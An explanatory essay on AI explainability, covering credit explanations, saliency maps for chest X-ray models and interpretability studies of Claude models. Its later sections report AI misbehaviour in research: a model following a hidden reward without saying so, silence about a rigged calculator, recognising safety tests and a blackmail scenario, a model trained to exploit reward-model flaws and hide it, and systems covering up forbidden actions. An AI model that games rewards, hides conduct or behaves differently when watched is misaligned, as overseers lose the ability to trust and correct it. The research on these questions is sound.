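Górski worries that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law and the customer learns nothing useful. A bank might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. She would then know what the model did, but not why the bank was entitled to count her age against her. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, a bank must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to argue that her age is relevant information of this kind.

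This would give her something to dispute. But a bank's lawyers can write a good justification for almost any refusal, including one the model reached for other reasons. A justification is therefore useful only alongside a faithful account of the calculation, which is why Górski's proposal to require both is better than replacing one with the other.

Another reason for caution is that explanations may make people less likely to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that they had lost a court case in which the court used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence in the reliability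 of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers see this as evidence that explanations can strengthen the legitimacy of courts. People have less reason to appeal if an explanation shows them that a ruling was correct. But feeling treated with respect contributed most to trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a polite explanation of a wrong ruling could produce the same feeling. The participants were imagining a case, and real defendants with more to lose might appeal anyway. Still, the CJEU requires explanations so that people can contest decisions, and this experiment suggests that receiving an explanation will make some people less likely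 to do so.

Some philosophers doubt that there should be such a right. As Huang and Grote summarise the debate, critics say that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than human officials and companies, who often don't fully explain their decisions either. Others argue that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use a technical explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right, arguing that people need to know how institutions make decisions so that they can look after their own interests, whether by planning ahead or by objecting to a mistake. Counterfactuals answer part of the criticism, because they are easy to produce and rely on reasoning about what might have happened, which children learn between the ages of about five and twelve.

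The Austrian cases offer a more practical defence of the right to an explanation. CK's demand for an explanation revealed that the score D&B had sent her contradicted the assessment used to refuse her a phone contract. In the case decided in May 2025, which began with a complaint filed in December 2018, the agency had denied holding any specific score for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had given other companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, and that these, too, meant "very good creditworthiness".

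## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A lender can list the facts that counted against an applicant, but a model that reads X-rays receives only pixels. Developers usually explain its output with a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that affected the output most. In 2020, heat maps helped show that a popular way of building COVID-19 detectors produced models that relied on the wrong features.

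Many researchers had reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they usually published instructions for building the networks, not the trained networks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) therefore built a typical model of this kind and tested what it had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

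They also copied the usual training data. A public collection supplied 408 X-rays taken from scientific articles and websites, and 312 of them showed patients with COVID-19. Another 112,120 came from a single American hospital, and none of those patients had the disease. Since every positive image came from the public collection and almost every negative image came from the hospital, a model could do very well just by recognising the source, which researchers call shortcut learning.

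The model reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model had lost about half its advantage over chance. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a model on the Spanish images, hoping that positive and negative cases from one region would offer fewer shortcuts. This model scored 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the original ones.

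Simpler models did no better on unfamiliar images. The gap in performance also remained when the researchers counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the two datasets might have defined the disease differently. Articles tend to print X-rays with obvious signs, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

### Letters, arrows and shoulders

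The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The letters differed in style between the two sources, and the arrows appeared only in the public collection.

DeGrave and colleagues also used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained GANs to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. To make an image look positive, the GANs made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of COVID-19. But the GANs also added or removed letters and changed the brightness at the edges. The generated images are visual counterfactual explanations. They can show what would have to change in a corner that a heat map marks as important.

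A GAN learns how the datasets differ, whether or not the detectors use those differences. When the researchers gave the altered images to the detectors, the predictions usually flipped, so the detectors relied on much of what the GANs had changed.

The researchers edited images by hand to test individual features. They swapped the letters between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the prediction for the positive image as much, and only four raised the prediction for the negative image more. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners raised the probability from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%.

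These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they show the effect of changing one thing. They don't show how much of the model's overall accuracy came from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that most of it did, partly because some shortcuts probably also worked in Spain.

### Turning gradients into a heat map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, make a heat map from the gradient of the model's score with respect to each pixel:

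M = |∂S / ∂x|

Here S is the score for a class, such as "dog", x is the brightness of a pixel and M is the pixel's value on the map. If slightly brightening one pixel raises the score at a rate of 0.03, and slightly brightening another lowers it at a rate of 0.05, the second pixel looks brighter on the map because the method ignores the sign. The program calculates every gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

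Such maps tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, produces smoother maps from activations deeper in the network. Networks that read images usually contain filters, which are small sets of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, with high values where its pattern appears. Filters in later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but their grids are coarser. Grad-CAM usually works on the last grids:

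1. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients within each grid to get one weight per filter.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains, and enlarge the map to fit the image.

In symbols, the map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the grid of filter k and αₖ is its weight. The table applies this formula to an invented network with three filters that each divide an X-ray into four regions.

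| Region | Cloudy patches (weight 0.5) | Letter-like edges (weight 2) | Clear lung (weight −1) | Total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

The upper left is brightest because of a letter, but its total would also have been 6 if it had contained cloudy patches with an activation of 12 instead of the letter. The finished map keeps only the total, so it shows where the model's score is sensitive but not which pattern the model detected there. A bright lung could mean disease or an unusually sharp image. Filters in real networks aren't labeled, so a developer couldn't just look up the pattern.

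The totals before step 4 add up to 4.5. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, in a common type of network, this sum is the class score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image and gives no independent evidence of whether the score is right.

DeGrave and colleagues used a different method, Expected Gradients, which compares the patient's X-ray with COVID-negative images from the training data. It gradually blends each image into the patient's X-ray, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies them by the difference in brightness between the two images at each pixel. As with SHAP, the result can depend on the comparison images, although the researchers got similar maps with images from the other dataset.

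### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map that explains what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. They also compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images.

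Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from Guided Backpropagation, failed too. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value had mixed results. The signs of the values in their maps changed, but a person could still make out the pictured bird in the maps after the researchers had randomised several layers.

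Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Its output also looks like a sensible explanation, because most of the outlines in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. In its tests, Guided Backpropagation also passes on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. The choice of test images may therefore have caused some of the original failures. The paper still agrees that nobody should explain or debug a model with a map that does not depend on that model.

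Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients, so DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to check their maps another way. In 100 X-rays, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest importance in the maps with pixels from an average COVID-positive image. This changed the model's output more than replacing random pixels did.

### Clinicians who saw biased advice

Even a faithful map helps a doctor only if it leads to better decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

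Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another linked heart failure to being overweight, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its maps highlighted body fat.

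Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the maps, clinicians regained about two of the eleven points of accuracy they had lost when using the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

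The biased maps showed the fault about as plainly as a heat map can, but they did not keep the clinicians from being misled. DeGrave and colleagues were looking for faults and had compared many images, whereas a clinician had only one patient's prediction and a map whose bright bones might have seemed incidental.

Wrong AI advice can strongly sway even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

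### Trials with a benefit, and trials without

Some studies have found that heat maps help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays when they had heat maps. The maps also helped them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, an ability that Jabbour's clinicians lacked. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 16 specialists and 18 difficult spine X-rays in which a system with activation maps improved accuracy and confidence. Both results suggest that explanations can help people who know the images well.

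Other evidence points away from that conclusion. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. That work appears to be *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), whose title includes the important condition that the advice is correct.

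*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the 51 studies it reviewed. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

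Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% said it was important that AI explain a diagnosis. Yet half the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. Doctors' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanations will protect patients.

### Maps that look right on wrong results

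Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heat map could at least warn of individual errors when a model moves to a new hospital. They trained two networks on X-rays from the American hospital that had supplied DeGrave's negative images. They tested the networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so a warning would have been useful.

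In a Stanford study, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings with the better network, compared with 88.8% for single points marked by radiologists. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. This mostly did not separate correct findings from wrong ones, because a confident false alarm is usually also based on something inside the chest.

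The model's confidence was a better guide to its errors than the maps were, although a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the better network's reported findings were wrong. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% were wrong, compared with 50.3% among the half with the most chest-centred maps. At the original hospital, selecting by the maps gave slightly more errors than keeping every finding. Both networks had passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on the model and still be little help in spotting its mistakes.

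Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers, who might notice more than whether a map centres on the chest. But showing doctors the confidence score is also risky. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found in an experiment with 28 health professionals that high scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. Hospitals may do better to use the score without showing it to doctors, for example to choose which results need a second reading.

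### Testing or inspection?

These results support the view that clinical testing matters more than explanation. DeGrave's model would have failed in Spain with or without a heat map, and a trial was needed to measure how much biased advice harmed clinicians' decisions. Testing also reveals faults that don't appear on heat maps. One of Chapagai's networks detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at its original hospital but 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients there fairly well. The cut-off was wrong for the new hospital, and staff could correct it using a sample of their own labelled X-rays.

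DeGrave and colleagues reply that a test at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at both sites. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both, a detector could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. They conclude that explanation should be required before clinical use. But a heat map might also miss that shortcut, because the signs of a patient's sex may be spread across the whole chest.

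Shortcuts can also be found without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each check for a particular kind of shortcut. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is present in the data. These models revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset. But someone has to think of a shortcut before building a detector for it. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to identify letters and shoulders as possible shortcuts, which they could then test by editing the images.

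A hospital should therefore use clinical tests to decide whether to adopt a model, while the model's developers use heat maps to find out what else to test. The developers need to examine many maps because a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, as Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

Transparency about the training data could have let researchers predict the problem before training began, because all the COVID-19 images came from one source and almost all the others from another. Even in the Spanish data, which seemed safer, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58% of the images in the COVID-19 collection but only 5% of those in the negative collection. DeGrave and colleagues want researchers to report such details routinely and recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

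## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A user can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which nobody can do with a network that reads X-rays. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. They asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

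Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one. The researchers traced the activations that led to 95 and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a sum that ends in 5. The invented points below show how two such paths can together produce an answer that neither would produce alone.

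| Possible answer | Points for being near 92 | Points for ending in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 105 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to reduce its errors, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation.

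The model's reply is a post-hoc explanation. It is clear and its arithmetic is correct, so a user who checked it would find no mistake. It is still unfaithful, because it doesn't describe how the model computed the answer. The only way to discover this was to follow the computation, which is interpretation in the sense used here. The mismatch is harmless in arithmetic, but it would matter if a bank asked a language model why it had turned down a loan applicant, because the reply could be just as fluent and have just as little to do with the decision.

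### Concepts spread over many neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position using many neurons, small units whose activations make up much of the model's internal activity.

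Many neurons in such a network seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers gave up on trying to find out what each neuron stands for. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts if "Texas" activated only the first, "rabbit" only the second and "addition" both. Neither neuron would stand for a single concept, but the pattern across both would identify the concept as long as only one was present.

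Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a second network to reproduce the output of the MLPs. It uses features, the patterns that stand for concepts, in place of neurons. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖w‖ × a)

Here y is the output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the second network's reconstruction of it, a is a feature's activation and ‖w‖ is the size of that feature's output weights. The researchers choose λ and c. The first sum penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the total is lowest when the network uses few features at a time. Researchers call such features sparse. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at any one token.

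The features come without labels, so the researchers name each one by looking at texts that activate it and judging what they have in common. For addition, they more systematically recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

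### Drawing the graph

Once the features are trained, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with them and keep the original attention layers. The result, which they call a replacement model, only roughly copies the original. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for half of the prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

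To study one prompt, they correct the replacement model by adding whatever it got wrong at each step. These corrections, called error nodes, make its output identical to the original's, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also fix the attention layers' behaviour at what it was for that prompt. After that, the influences on a feature simply add up, much as points did in the pneumonia model. The influence of one feature on another is

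influence = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

An attribution graph is a drawing of these influences. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node adds to or subtracts from the next. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important nodes, typically nine out of ten, which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers have to group these by meaning, by hand, before the graph can be read as something like "6 and 9, so the sum ends in 5".

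### Swapping Texas for California

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude. Researchers test these by changing activations inside Claude itself and observing the output.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The graph showed a direct link of this kind from Dallas to Austin, but also two steps of reasoning, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

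When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this result, so the intermediate step of identifying the state must have contributed to the answer.

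The researchers ran a similar test on the *Polymer* citation. When they replaced the features for "a 6 plus a 9" with those for "a 9 plus a 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the memorised table's entry for 9 plus 9.

The test also supported the conclusion that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts a line, although the researchers had assumed that it looked for one only when it reached the last word. They asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

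These tests provide much stronger evidence than the surrogate models used to explain credit scores or COMPAS, which only have to match the black box's outputs. But the tests do not confirm every arrow in a graph. The technique holds activations in the earlier layers at set values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

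### What the graphs leave out

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. They call the cases "existence proofs", meaning that the mechanism operates in that example but may not operate in others. For instance, they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their features did not capture the planning.

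The largest gap is attention. Because the researchers hold attention patterns fixed, they can see what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seemed to help produce "large" by changing which tokens the attention layers drew information from. The graph couldn't show this step, although it was central to the answer.

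The replacement model can also reach the same output as the original through different steps. The graph for Dallas shows that the model connected the city with Texas, but it doesn't show which training documents the model learned the connection from.

Few people can use the method because it requires the model's weights, an expensive second network and someone trained to read the graphs. Anthropic can examine Claude this way, but the person who asked for 36 + 59 has only Claude's explanation that it carried the 1.

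### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, another Anthropic team published a method whose results anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation, here meaning the whole list of numbers at one token in one layer, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The researchers train the two together to minimise

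‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in it.

This can work even if the text is false or unreadable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team now starts by training both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They show it a piece of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce a summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the verbaliser starts out imitating one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

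The measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The models score 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

### Tests of the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also became more informative during training on five tasks with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

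In another test, the researchers repeated the rabbit poem with Opus 4.6. They edited the description of the activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the poem ended in "mouse" or "house".

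The edit may have worked only because it pushed the model towards the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but hid a line of code in its instructions that promised a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit included no instruction to do so. However, the model's behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the version of Claude that outside customers use.

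The verbaliser's main weakness is that it invents details. For a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage never mentions. The source was plausible for that subject, and false claims usually have some such connection with the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But false claims were common throughout, and further training did not make them rarer.

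Researchers can catch these errors by comparing the verbaliser's output with the text. They can't do the same for a description of what the model was about to do or what it took its situation to be, which is what they most want to know. The verbaliser is itself a black box and may add conclusions that were never in the activation. By the definitions used here, its output is therefore an explanation of the activations and needs the same scrutiny as any other explanation.

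### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and descriptions of the activations kept referring to a Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other conversations, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

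This made them suspect the training data. They searched it and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. None of the explanations of loan decisions or X-rays led back to particular training examples like this. But the descriptions only gave the researchers a hypothesis, which they confirmed by searching the data.

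In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. The model's failure to mention the conflict could look like deliberate deception, and the descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer.

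The team also wanted to know whether the model recognised safety tests as tests, since it might behave better in them than in ordinary use. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. They counted 4% of ordinary programming sessions, two sessions in all, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's written text never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

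The method picks up something the written text leaves out. But a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model estimated a 20% chance that it was being tested, and sampling more tokens would have produced higher rates. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found fewer signs that the model suspected a test than appeared in the written text, because the passage that mentioned a test was short and the sample mostly missed it.

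In the most demanding trial, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to misbehave. They had given it a fictional paper about the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents that could read the activation descriptions could identify the cause without seeing any training data. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had the fictional paper in its own weights and may have drawn some of the answer from there. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not the idea that connected them.

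The amount of computation required limits how widely Anthropic can use the method. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the verbaliser on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

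### Can anyone take a whole network apart?

Attribution graphs were part of a larger plan to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce everything it does. Researchers now disagree about whether this is possible and whether it is the best use of their time.

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems in AI safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods. The team therefore wants to judge its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks connected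 to safety.

This guards against spending years on elegant descriptions that help nobody. But researchers can only measure progress on tasks that already exist, and they often can't predict how a basic discovery will be useful. The finding about addition solved no safety problem, yet it is among the clearest demonstrations that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong.

A challenge from the opposite direction came from Nick Cammarata at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition but now thinks that he and others misread it. The best-known confusing neurons came from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its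 last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

For language models, his preliminary estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

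The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He sees this as natural growth from a single idea, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact percentage and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

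Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), supports him with more formal tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) cites one result as evidence that few neurons matter at a time: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The writer also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for models with secret designs. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

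Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which was part of their work for the company's fellowship programme. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. To read these contributions, they used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

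One example shows why neurons had looked confusing. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description based only on what activated the neuron had missed this connection.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, so changing a few rarely makes the model get it wrong. Most of these neurons stand for related concepts, which suggests that a person could still understand how the model recalls the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering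 the model.

If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers could draw attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, an option that Ameisen and colleagues already mention, instead of from millions of substitute features that copy the model imperfectly. To learn why the model gave a particular answer, they would still have to explain attention and work out how thousands of readable parts combine.

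Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it will continue some basic science. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

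Lindsey's other reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators need to know why the model acted as it did, and they cannot wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

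## Why an AI agent broke the rules of a test

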